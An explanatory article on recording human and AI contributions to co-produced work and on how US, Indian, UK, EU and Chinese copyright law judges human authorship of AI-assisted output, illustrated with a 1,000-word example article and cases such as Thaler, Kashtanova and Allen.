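# Documenting Human and Machine Contribution in Work Made with AI

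## What co-produced work is and what a record of it must show

A co-produced work is a text, image, program or invention to which both a person and an AI system contributed. Examples include a student's essay that a chatbot tidied up and a software update that an AI agent wrote and an engineer approved. Such work has become ordinary since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and several institutions have to decide how to treat it. US copyright law protects only expression that a human being created, so the Copyright Office has to ask where the expression came from. Patent offices ask who conceived an invention, meaning who formed the complete idea of it in their mind. Journals, schools and employers want to know who will take responsibility for the result. All of them need some account of the work's provenance, that is, who or what made each part, when, and with which tools.

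### From spelling correction to agents

At its lightest, machine help corrects spelling and grammar without changing the meaning or sentence structure. When a person asks a model to shorten or reword a paragraph, the model chooses some of the words, but the thought is still the person's. Translation replaces every word but is meant to keep the thought. In drafting, the model produces the first text from the person's instruction or outline, and the person then keeps it, changes it or throws it away. Material is AI-edited if a person made it and a model then changed it, and AI-generated if a model produced it first.

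Agents are at the far end of this range. They are programs built around a language model that carry out a task in many steps and change files themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the AI company's staff moved along the range. Until 2023, people wrote the code. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files. Agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Prose writing is moving in the same direction, with Grammarly and Microsoft Word both offering agents that act on the document directly.

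A single paragraph can pass through several of these stages in an afternoon. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes a typical sequence: the author drafts the paragraph, has an AI proofread it, thinks about rewording a sentence, asks the AI for a citation, and finally has it shorten the paragraph. A later reader would learn almost nothing about such a paragraph from a label reading "human" or "AI". Such cases are common. Writing makes up about 40% of the work-related messages people send to ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI study that Xiao cites.

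How much of the world's writing now comes from AI depends heavily on what one counts. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 through a detector, a program that estimates from the finished text alone whether, or how far, AI contributed. It flagged 10% of the pages as showing significant signs of AI authorship. Many webpages are older than ChatGPT, and among those that appeared after its release, the share was over a third. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, looked only at articles and found that 49.9% of new ones in the first quarter of 2026 were primarily AI-generated. That share has stayed around half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

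For code, the broadest count comes from GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing software. Developers there propose a change by opening a pull request, which goes through a review before it becomes part of the project. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, some 110 million, began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, explains that GitHub counts first drafts, not lines, and that a human reviewer may still adjust or reject the draft. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of code that agents wrote. It is also a minimum, because it includes only agents that GitHub can detect. A suggestion that a programmer accepts from an autocomplete tool usually leaves no trace in the project.

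### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks "did AI make this?" may want to know how much the person contributed, which parts the AI made, or who answers for the result. Human contribution covers everything a person supplied: ideas, instructions, wording, selection, arrangement and checking. Provenance concerns which parts the AI made, passage by passage. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to answer for a work and bear the consequences of its errors. Inferring the answer to one of these questions from the answer to another can easily lead to mistakes.

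Suppose a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and has a model translate it into English. The model chooses every English word, so marking the AI-made parts would mark the whole paper. But the researcher supplied the findings, the argument, the order of the sections and a complete Portuguese text, so the large AI share does not mean that the human contribution was small.

*AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes a similar mistake about video. After several AI-made clips went viral, some viewers who disliked AI announced that they would take a character for themselves, since nobody could own it. Guadamuz, a copyright scholar, bets that many such characters would qualify for copyright because their makers created them by traditional methods and only afterwards animated them with AI tools. The viewers were right that AI had produced the footage, but they drew a conclusion from this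 about the character, which has a separate history.

Accountability can be separate from both. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that this code is subject to engineers' approval. An engineer who reads an agent's change and approves it as it stands has contributed some checking and a decision but no code, and may still have to explain the change when it fails. Conversely, nobody answers for an anonymous pamphlet, even if one person wrote every word of it without AI.

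### An article of 1,000 words

The example throughout is an invented article of 1,000 words. A person supplied the argument and the outline, and a model drafted most of the text. The person then reworded some of the draft and added passages of their own. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A real article of this length would normally have more than 1,000 tokens, but for simplicity each word here counts as one.

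| Part of the final text | Words | Who worded it first | Who settled the final wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's words, left as they stood | 600 | Model | Model |
| Model's words, reworded by the person | 150 | Model | Person |
| Person's own words | 250 | Person | Person |

The AI share of this article is 60% if one counts only the words that stand as the model wrote them, and 75% if one also counts the 150 words in passages that the model drafted and the person reworded. The person's share is then 40% or 25%. Each figure is right for some purpose, but "AI wrote 60%" is of little use until the reader knows how the reworded passages were counted. Many surveys simplify further. According to UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney, an earlier round of Graphite's study counted an article as AI-generated if more than half of its content was. That rule would classify this article as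 AI-generated and leave the person's 250 words unrecorded.

The percentages leave out the argument and outline, because these have no word count of their own. They may well be the most valuable part of the article. Their legal significance is a separate issue, and a copyright office, a patent office and a journal editor could each weigh them differently.

### What people declare, what others infer, and what software records

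A disclosure is a statement by the person responsible for a work that they used AI, and sometimes how. It takes little effort and can cover things that no software recorded, such as where the argument came from. But it depends on the person's honesty and memory, and people are poor at recalling which words and ideas were their own. A disclosure can also be vague. "I used AI to help draft this article" would be true of the example, and would be just as true if the model had supplied 50 words or 950.

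Declared figures for code have the same weaknesses. In DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), developers at more than 400 companies reported that on average 51.9% of their code was AI-authored, up from 27.4% a quarter earlier. DX, which studies how software teams work, defines AI-authored code as code that AI generated "without major human rewrites". By that definition, the 600 untouched words in the example would count as AI-authored, and whether the other 150 did would depend on how thoroughly the person had reworked them. DX warns that developers may underreport AI's share when agents work unattended and overreport it when they believe their employer rewards AI use. It treats the answers as estimates of how much work people delegate to AI. This seems sensible, since few developers can have counted lines.

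Inference starts from the finished work and needs no cooperation from its maker. Bestvater and colleagues used it on their webpages, and their older samples give a rough idea of the error. In snapshots from 2021 and the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages, presumably most of them falsely. An error of that size barely affects an estimate of 10% across thousands of pages, but it would matter a good deal to someone whose essay was falsely flagged.

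Different histories can produce much the same text, a problem that better detector accuracy alone would not remove. *HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes four histories that detectors cannot reliably identify. A person may draft a text and have AI polish it, draft it in another language and have AI translate it, or write unaided in a style that resembles a model's. Or a model may write the draft and a person polish it. A teacher who allows AI polishing and forbids AI drafting needs to distinguish the first case from the last, but a high detector score is compatible with both. In the 1,000-word article, a detector might correctly report heavy AI involvement but could not show that the outline came from the person.

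Recorded evidence is collected while the work is being made. A process log may hold keystrokes, prompts, the suggestions a writer accepted, or the successive saved changes to a program. Zhu and colleagues built a writing platform that collects such evidence, and argue that the platform should issue it instead of leaving the writer to assert it. Some methods fall between recording and inference. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a generator adds to its output and that a matching test can check for in the finished text. Signed metadata is a record of origin attached to the file, with a cryptographic signature that makes later changes detectable.

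Records also have gaps that are easy to misread. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026 to its model Claude. Its leaders have publicly put the figure at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. The production lines not attributed to Claude, just under 20%, are not all human code. The company says that its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and that other software generated some of the remaining lines automatically. Likewise, in any log that marks only what the AI did, the unmarked work is not necessarily human.

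Software also has to record the link between old and new wording when the change happens, or someone has to guess at it later. Saved copies of the 1,000-word article from before and after the person's revisions would not fully show which words were among the 150 reworded and which were among the 250 new ones. Xiao points out that correcting a word can leave the same two versions as deleting it and then writing a replacement independently.

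A usable record of the example would therefore need the model's output and the person's later changes, tied to particular passages, to show which parts the AI made. It would also need the outline and the instructions to show what the person contributed. Software will have those only if the person wrote them where it could see them, so it would miss an argument worked out on a walk. For accountability, the record would need the name of somebody who accepted the finished article. Somebody would still have to check the 600 words, because even a complete history doesn't show whether the text is good. Xiao built a system, Reactant, that stores each request to an AI agent together with the text before and after, and states that such a record does not establish that the agent understood the request or that the resulting text is correct.

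## How US copyright law separates human from machine expression

US copyright protects human expression, meaning the particular words, lines or sounds that a person gave a work, and leaves facts and ideas free for everyone. The AI share of a work, whether 60% or 75% for the 1,000-word article, therefore does not determine who owns it. A person can own a single paragraph of a mostly AI-generated text. Someone who planned a whole work and spent weeks on it can still own very little of the result.

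### The author has to be a person

The US Constitution allows Congress to protect the writings of "authors", and the Copyright Act covers "original works of authorship" that somebody has fixed in a lasting form. Neither defines an author. The usual definition comes from the Supreme Court's 1884 ruling in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*. A lithographic company had copied a studio portrait of Oscar Wilde and argued that a photograph has no author, because a camera makes it. The Court held that an author is "he to whom anything owes its origin", and that the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, was the author because he had given the picture its form by posing Wilde, choosing the costume and draperies, and arranging the light. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) the Court added that a work needs only slight creativity, but that hard work without creativity is not enough.

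Copyright claims to works from non-human sources have failed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) cites two such cases. In the first, the words of a book supposedly came from spiritual beings. The court refused protection for the messages but allowed it for the human selection and arrangement of them. In the second, a monkey had taken photographs with a camera, and the court noted that the Copyright Act refers to an author's widow and children, which implies that authors are human. The Office's present treatment of AI output is similar to the court's treatment of the spiritual messages.

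Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, brought the first US case about AI. In 2018 he applied to register an image, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, which he described as "autonomously created by a computer algorithm running on a machine", and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as the author. The U.S. Copyright Office refused. A district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. did the same in March 2025. According to the Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief from a later case, the appeals court reasoned that the Copyright Act requires every work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being" because many of its provisions make sense only for people. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children.

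*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is a narrow decision. Thaler said he had played no part in generating the image, so the court did not need to decide how much human involvement would have been enough. It did not consider his argument that he was the author because he had built and used the program, since he had waived that argument before the Copyright Office. It also did not decide whether the Constitution, as distinct from the Copyright Act, requires a human author.

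The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. This leaves the lower ruling standing but does not endorse its reasoning or bind other courts. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, treats it as settled that an AI cannot be the author, but leaves open how far a person can claim what an AI generated. India has made its own decision on the same image.

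### From application to certificate

Copyright arises automatically, without registration, when an author fixes a work in a tangible form. Registration matters mainly in disputes, because US owners need it to enforce their rights in court and a certificate creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid. The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies largely on what applicants tell it.

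Applicants must disclose AI-generated material. The U.S. Copyright Office directs them to its Standard Application, where they name the human author and briefly describe what that person made in the "Author Created" field. Someone who wrote part of a text claims that part, and someone who creatively combined their own material with AI output can claim the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the two. Applicants should not list an AI system or its developer as an author merely because they used the system.

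Applicants disclaim AI-generated content that is more than *de minimis* (trivial) by describing it under "Material Excluded". The description can be as short as "text generated by artificial intelligence" and doesn't have to list tools or percentages. An applicant who doesn't know how to fill in the form can state that the work contains AI-generated material, and the Office will get in touch. Sometimes it will reply that there is nothing to disclaim.

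The examiner then decides whether a person made the expression with the computer as an assisting instrument, or whether the machine conceived and executed it. The Office has framed the question this way since 1965, when it first received computer-made works. The answer is often hard to tell from the finished picture or text, so the examiner may write to the applicant to ask how the tool worked and what the person did with it. The examiner may register the work, ask the applicant to narrow the claim, or refuse registration. After a refusal, the applicant may ask for reconsideration twice and then go to court.

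A limited registration covers the human-authored parts of a work and excludes the AI-generated parts. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that the same treatment applies to works made without AI. A publisher who registers a new edition of an old novel, with a new introduction and illustrations, must also disclaim the novel so that courts and the public can see what the certificate covers. Using AI does not bar registration. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and a year later it put the number of registered works created using AI in the thousands.

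The U.S. Copyright Office may cancel a registration if it learns that the applicant left AI material out of the application and did not correct the omission. In an infringement suit, a court may disregard the registration, but only if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth. While the application is pending, the applicant can report the omission, and staff will add a note to the file. After registration, the applicant can correct it with a supplementary registration that describes the human contribution and disclaims the AI material.

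### A person's own expression in the output

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) is the fullest account of how the Office judges what people contribute. After receiving more than 10,000 public comments, about half of them on copyrightability, the Office concluded that existing law could deal with AI without amendment. Its announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), describes AI output as protectable only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". A film-maker who removes a crowd from a scene with an AI tool loses no copyright protection, and neither does a novelist who asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes the book without copying from it.

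A person has a good copyright claim when they feed their own work into an AI system and that work is still visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova made a hand drawing of a mask-like face with roses, uploaded it, and prompted the system for a photorealistic cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*. The registration covers the parts of the drawing that survive, such as the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the shape and placement of four leaves. Kashtanova disclaimed what the system added, including the lighting and the realistic depth of the lips and rosebuds.

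By contrast, the Copyright Office refused to register *Suryast*, an image the applicant made by putting a photograph into a program and telling it to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. A photograph can be as protectable as a drawing, but the Office found that this one did not show clearly in the output and that the applicant had too little control over the rest.

Testing whether the original is perceptible works for pictures, since an examiner can compare the original and the output side by side, but the test is harder to apply to text. The report mentions a first-person story that a system converts to the third person, where most of the author's sentences would remain. In the researcher's paper that a model translated from Portuguese, none of the original words remain, although the structure and the examples do. The researcher is still in a fairly strong position because they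 own the Portuguese text and with it the right to control translations. They may therefore lose less protection with an AI share of 100% than the writer of the 1,000-word article loses with 60%.

### Arranging and altering what a model made

People can also add authorship after the model has finished. Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and got its pictures from Midjourney, an image generator, after giving it "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. The Office registered the book, then learned about Midjourney, and in February 2023 decided to replace the registration with a narrower one. The new certificate covers the text and Kashtanova's choice of pictures and their placement with the words on each page, but not the pictures themselves. Reprinting the comic would very likely infringe, but copying a single picture from it probably would not. The Office accepted that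 Kashtanova's edits to individual images could count as human authorship.

The U.S. Copyright Office generally won't register a compilation of only two or three elements based on their arrangement. When someone edits AI output, copyright covers only their changes, much as it does when an editor revises an old text. How substantial the changes must be depends on the case, and the bar is the low one set in *Feist*. The report also discusses tools that let a user mark one region of a picture and have the model regenerate only that region. Unlike prompts alone, these tools can let the user control where individual elements go.

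A picture may qualify for copyright registration even if no person drew any part of it. Invoke, a company that makes image-generation software, obtained a registration for *A Single Piece of American Cheese* on 30 January 2025, the day after the Copyright Office released its report. Invoke's chief executive, Kent Keirsey, had generated a starting image and then regenerated selected regions of it, about 35 times in all. The Office at first refused registration for lack of human authorship, but changed its decision after Invoke supplied a time-lapse video of the process. Because a model generated every region, the registration protects only the selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material. That protection is thin, and an examiner's decision doesn't bind a court.

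### Why prompts alone fall short

The Copyright Office's most disputed conclusion is that prompts did not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors, given the technology generally available in January 2025. A prompt may be copyrightable, but that copyright does not extend to the picture or story a model makes from it.

The legal argument starts from cases about commissioned work. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a charity had conceived a sculpture and given the sculptor detailed suggestions. The Supreme Court held that the sculptor was an author, and an appeals court treated the charity's suggestions and directions as unprotectable ideas. But a person who delegates the execution can sometimes still be the author. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a man who told a printer exactly how to combine a set of maps could be the author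 of the result, because the printer's work was little more than transcription. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that AI might someday work like that printer, but it found that current systems worked more like the sculptor.

As part of its evidence, the US Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of instructions about light, focus and composition. The image included the cat and the pipe, but not the highly detailed wood the Office had requested. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring, pose or facial expression, so the system supplied them. It also added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a much different cat. The Office inferred that the system had determined most of the expression.

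Variation between runs is weaker evidence of machine expression than gaps in the prompt are. Many image generators start from random visual noise, and a user who fixes the seed, the number that sets this noise, can get nearly the same picture each time. But that user still hasn't chosen the cat's breed if the prompt left it out. Some systems also rewrite a prompt internally before acting on it, which adds another step between the user's words and the result.

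In the Copyright Office's view, revising a prompt repeatedly doesn't make the user the author of the output. The Office regards each new prompt as another roll of the dice, after which the user accepts or rejects the result. Under *Feist*, the hours spent doing this don't count toward copyright protection.

### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* is the main test of that position. It won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and Allen applied to register it that September without mentioning AI. The Office found out through press coverage, and Allen then explained that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. He had picked one of four images Midjourney generated, asked for variations on it, selected one of those, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with two upscaling tools.

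According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the examiner accepted that the retouching showed "new creative authorship" and offered to consider a registration limited to it. Allen wanted to register the whole picture and declined to disclaim the Midjourney image. The Office refused his application and two requests for reconsideration, and he sued in September 2024.

Allen's case draws heavily on photography. In August 2025, he told the court that his use of AI was equivalent to using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. A camera also captures much that nobody planned, and *Sarony* established that a machine's part in making a picture does not rule out an author. The Office agrees, but responds that photographers own only the features that reflect their decisions. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures*, the court held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter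 piggyback did not extend to their pose, their clothing or the church behind them.

This is a good answer to a claim of authorship over every element of the picture. It is less conclusive on whether Allen authored anything in the Midjourney image, since he says his prompts dealt with composition, colour and tone, and some of Sarony's choices were similar. However, Sarony actually arranged the draperies and the light, while the Office regards asking for a certain tone as giving Midjourney an idea to carry out. Judging how specific Allen's requests were would require reading his prompts, but he refused to disclose them, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick.

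Allen also relies on his persistence. In comments that the U.S. Copyright Office received for its report, a publishers' association compared a user who keeps prompting to a painter who keeps working on a canvas until it matches the picture in mind. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, instead compared prompting to a roulette wheel. The painter comparison assumes that each attempt builds on the last. In its court brief, the Copyright Office replies that nothing in the record shows that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the 624th. That seems right about the prompts, but the variations step did build on an earlier image, producing new ones similar in style and composition to the one Allen had picked. He therefore had more influence than a roulette player, but only over whole images.

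Allen also relies on *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts*, in which a court suggested that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder may adopt the resulting slip as his own. The Office points out that the slip would still come from the engraver's hand. In his comments for the report, law professor Daniel Gervais drew a comparison to someone who goes to a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one, which does not make that person its author.

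The objection most likely to grow stronger is that users are gaining control over what the models produce. Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, argued that a sufficiently detailed prompt should already make its writer the author when the output reflects their original conception. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that a different conclusion may follow if users gain more control over expression, but adds that automatic prompt rewriting could reduce that control. Its brief in Allen's case does not cover image models from early 2025 onwards, which can edit a picture on plain-English instructions. The 2025 conclusion therefore depends on what the software could do, and its evidence is now almost two years old. An image made by having such a model change one thing at a time, and keep everything else, has a history more like that of *American Cheese*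 than that of Allen's image.

The court may not settle any of this. It reviews whether the Office acted reasonably on the record it had, a standard that favours the agency, and the record contains no prompts. A judge could uphold the refusal without ruling that prompts can never be enough. If Allen won, the court would probably send his application back to the Office for reconsideration, since the Office argues that the court cannot order it to register a work.

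McBrayer, a law firm, expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still described the case as undecided on 7 July. No decision had been found by early December, though the judge may have issued one.

### Claiming the 1,000-word article

In the article, the person could claim the 250 words they wrote and their changes to the 150 they reworded. Those changes are probably protectable if the person recast whole sentences, but probably not if they only swapped a few synonyms. The person would have to list the 600 words of untouched model text under "Material Excluded", because that is far more than a trivial amount. They might also claim the arrangement of their own passages among the model's, if there were more than two or three passages and ordering them involved some creative choice.

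The argument in a person's outline is an idea, and anyone may restate it. Copyright may protect the written outline as a text, but the person does not gain copyright in a model's draft of an article merely because the draft follows the outline. The person would have a stronger claim if a reader could still recognise sentences or a distinctive sequence of examples from the outline in the article. Separating a sequence of ideas from its expression was difficult long before AI.

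| Part of the article | Likely treatment | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| 600 words left as the model wrote them | Disclaim | The model's original output |
| 150 words the person reworded | Claim the changes if they are creative enough | Tracked changes against that output |
| 250 words of the person's own | Claim | Dated drafts |
| Order of the passages | Claim if there are enough parts and the order is creative | Successive versions of the whole article |
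| Argument and outline | No claim in the ideas; a possible claim in outline wording or detail that survives | The outline and the instructions |

A limited registration would give the person a claim against a website that copied the whole article. It would help much less against a website that copied only a block of the model's text. It would not help against a rival who made the same argument in new words, but that would be true even if the person had written the article alone. Similar sorting should work for a computer program, though copyright in AI-written software is in dispute.

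The form requires only brief descriptions, so the person would not have to send these records with the application, but would need them if an examiner asked questions, as one asked Allen, or if a defendant later challenged the registration. Whether a process log is good proof depends on how the software made it. The model's unedited first draft is probably the most useful record to keep, because without it the person would have to work out from memory which 600 words to disclaim.

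## How copyright law in other countries judges human contribution

In 2025 a man in Germany sued an acquaintance who had copied three logos from his website. The man had made the logos with an image generator. For one of them, he asked for a job-alert logo that merged a handshake with a bell, chose one of four results, and requested changes, such as different skin colours for the two hands and a more artistic bell. The judgment, *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (AG München, 2026), reproduces many of his prompts, so the handshake logo is a useful example for comparing copyright laws.

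Someone who made a work using only prompts could probably not register it in the US, because the Copyright Office does not accept prompts alone as authorship. Under Indian and UK law, authorship depends on who caused the computer to make the work. EU courts look for a person's own creative choices in the result. Chinese courts examine the prompts, settings and revisions, and increasingly want proof of them.

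### Who caused the work: India

Under a rule India adopted in 1994, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". Stephen Thaler tested the rule in May 2022 by applying to the Indian Copyright Office to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture he had failed to register in the US. He named himself as owner and his AI system DABUS as author, though his US application had named a different program, the Creativity Machine. The application in India was still pending in April 2026, when he asked a court to make the Office decide, according to the Delhi High Court's *Dr. Stephen L. Thaler versus Union of India* (2026).

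In the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), issued on 31 August, Registrar of Copyrights Unnat Pandit refused the application but accepted much of what a person claiming copyright in an AI-made picture would want to establish.

Thaler won on originality. To be original under Indian law, a work must not be a copy and must show a minimal degree of creativity. The Registrar found that the picture's arrangement of colours, forms and space met both requirements, since nobody had fixed the composition in advance and nothing showed that it reproduced an earlier work. The Office had earlier objected that a neural network merely completes statistical patterns. The Registrar answered that how the picture was made does not settle whether it is copied or commonplace.

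On authorship, Thaler argued that he was only the "upstream" cause of the final image and that DABUS, which had produced it without a prompt, was the immediate cause. The Registrar held that the Act makes no such distinction and that Thaler had caused the work to be created, even though DABUS carried out the last step. He had designed and configured the system, taken the photographs it learned from, chosen the accompanying words and sentences, written descriptions linking them to the photographs, and started the process. The order cites *Sarony*, the US ruling on the Oscar Wilde photograph, as support but not as binding authority. The US appeals court had left open whether Thaler himself was the author.

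Naming DABUS as the author also meant that Thaler could not show he owned the copyright. An author is normally the first owner of a copyright and can transfer it only by a signed document. Thaler accepted that DABUS was not a legal person, so it could neither own the copyright nor sign it over to him. The Registrar invited him to name himself as author. He would agree only if the register also recognised DABUS as the generator, and the Registrar rejected the application. Thaler may still seek registration with himself as author.

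Thaler said he refused because a register showing only his name would credit him with a picture he had not directly made and might not have had the skill to make. The Registrar replied that the register exists to show the public who holds the rights and can grant a licence. Whether its remarks column could carry a neutral note about DABUS was left for a future application. This seems right, because a person can be the legal author of a picture without the author field accurately showing how it was made, and a separate note could explain that.

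The order is confined to its facts, which were unusual because Thaler was the developer, trainer and user of his system. For a commercial image generator, these are different people. The Indian Copyright Office held that owning or building a system does not make someone the author of everything it produces. The author needs a close connection to the particular work, including creative control over its making. That requirement counts against the developer and in favour of the man with the handshake logo, who chose the subject and requested each revision. But he supplied no photographs or training material, and the order does not settle whether prompts alone would have been enough.

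### Who made the arrangements: the UK

Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 contains a similar rule for literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that have no human author. The legal author is whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", and protection lasts 50 years from creation. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the author of output from a general-purpose AI will usually be whoever typed the prompt. On that reading, the handshake logo would belong to the man who prompted it.

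However, section 9(3) applies only to original works, and UK courts now define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, bearing a personal touch. It is hard to see how a work without a human author could meet that definition. The UK Government thinks a court would probably give the section some effect, because Parliament clearly intended it to have one, but no case law shows how. India's Registrar avoided this problem by looking for creativity in the finished picture and treating authorship as a separate matter. A UK court would find that harder because its test is more closely tied to the author's personality.

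The UK government may remove the section before a court resolves this. Ministers in the 1980s wanted to encourage investment in AI and to protect things like weather maps, which were expensive to produce. Generating a picture now costs very little, and the US and China, which have no such rule, both attract more AI investment than the UK. In the government's consultation, 78% of online respondents who addressed the subject opposed keeping the protection. OpenAI said that removal would not affect it, because it claims no copyright in its models' output. But of the relatively few respondents who said how removal would affect their own organisation, 41% expected harm, and the most common worry was confusion.

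The government concluded that hardly anyone appeared to use the protection and proposed to remove it, while continuing to monitor its use. In March, Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, described removal as likely but deferred. In August, the Free Software Foundation Europe's guide *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) still listed the UK and Ireland as outliers on authorship. Removal would mainly affect text and images. AI-made music could still be protected as a sound recording, because that protection requires no human creativity and covers even a recording of birdsong.

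### A person's own choices in the result: the EU

EU law has no special rule for computer-generated works. The EU's Court of Justice has held that to be original, a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, meaning that it reflects the author's personality through free and creative choices. If technical requirements or rules leave no room for such choices, the result is not original.

In February 2026, the Munich Local Court dismissed a copyright claim over three logos generated with AI. The court accepted that a prompt could in principle make its writer an author, including through successive revisions, but only if the creative elements in the prompts dominate the output so strongly that the whole object counts as the person's own creation. The claimant has to prove this, and picking one of several results is not enough by itself.

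The laptop logo was the easiest of the three to judge, because the claimant had written only two lines asking for something simple but unusual for a website where people read legislation. For a logo showing an envelope in front of a columned building, he had written and tested a prompt of 1,700 characters. Its length did not help him, because effort does not earn copyright protection. Much of the prompt asked for qualities that could describe countless pictures, such as a "modern, minimal, and distinctly original" design. Other parts left the system to choose between waves, rays or circles and to add suitable colours. The court compared the prompt to a written commission for a human designer.

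The handshake logo was a closer case because the claimant had kept revising it. He compared himself to a sculptor who checks the statue after each cut. The court considered some of his requests, such as redoing a broken image, to be mere corrections. Others, such as asking for a "more artistic" bell, left the design to the system. His instruction to give the hands different skin colours, to represent diversity, was more specific, but the court thought it changed only a detail of a picture whose main features the system had already produced.

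That last point is debatable, since the two skin colours are among the first things a viewer would notice. The court asked whether his choices dominated the logo as a whole, which left little room to credit him for the colours. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, can register a person's contribution and exclude the rest, as it did with the drawing still visible in *Rose Enigma*.

The court did not object to randomness itself. Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author* illustrates this with Gerhard Richter's window in Cologne Cathedral. A computer program arranged its 11,263 glass squares, but Richter had chosen the 72 colours, specified how the patterns should mirror each other, and changed the result where squares happened to form numbers or faces. In 2025 a Cologne appeals court treated the window as a protected work, but nobody had disputed this, so the ruling is weak authority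 on computer-made art. The comparison is still useful because Richter's choices are identifiable in the glass in a way that a request for a "modern" style is not.

In April 2026, a higher court in Düsseldorf considered a photograph of a diving dog. The photographer's former business partner had fed it into AI software and published the comic-style result. The Decoder's *AI comic adaptation of copyrighted photo doesn't violate the original* reports that the court found no infringement because the new image had not taken protected features of the photograph, such as its framing and lighting. The court also addressed when an AI image can have its own copyright. According to heise's *AI images in copyright law*, purely machine-made output generally has none, and anyone claiming otherwise must prove that a person had significant creative influence. The partner might therefore be unable to use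 copyright to stop others from copying his version.

Taylor Wessing's *Once again no copyright protection for AI-generated output* (2026) places the Munich ruling with the majority of decisions, which refuse protection. Neither German court can settle the question for the whole EU.

### The record of prompts and revisions: China

China has no special rule for computer-generated works either, but its courts have been more willing to protect AI-made pictures. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, Liu had posted Li's AI-made image online without permission. The Beijing Internet Court held that such an image is protected if it reflects a person's original intellectual investment. According to CIPLawyer (2023), the court found this investment in how Li had selected and arranged prompts and settings. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

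Much the same activities did not make Jason Allen an author in the US, but the Beijing court treated Li's choice of inputs as creative work. According to CMS's *Li v Liu*, the court also held that Li should clearly state which AI model he had used, out of good faith and respect for the public's right to know. Li owed the public this disclosure even though he was the author, and it is similar to the separate note that Thaler wanted in India.

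Another Chinese claimant, who had edited an AI-made image in ordinary software, won compensation from two businesses. But a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim over AI-made pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. The news outlet PYMNTS reports that the court found little evidence of human creative choices and noted that the same prompts could not reproduce the original images exactly. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the ruling as closer to US practice.

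The lack of evidence is a better reason than the failed reproduction, because a photographer who cannot repeat a picture of a breaking wave is still its author.

In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court announced a decision, upheld on appeal, about an AI-generated picture of a cat pendant. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* says that claimants must explain their creative thinking, give the instructions they entered, describe how they selected and modified the results, and submit evidence for all this. The law firm Linklaters warns that courts will probably reject evidence reconstructed afterwards, and reports that the court recommended better traceability, which would mean AI platforms automatically saving prompts and generation logs.

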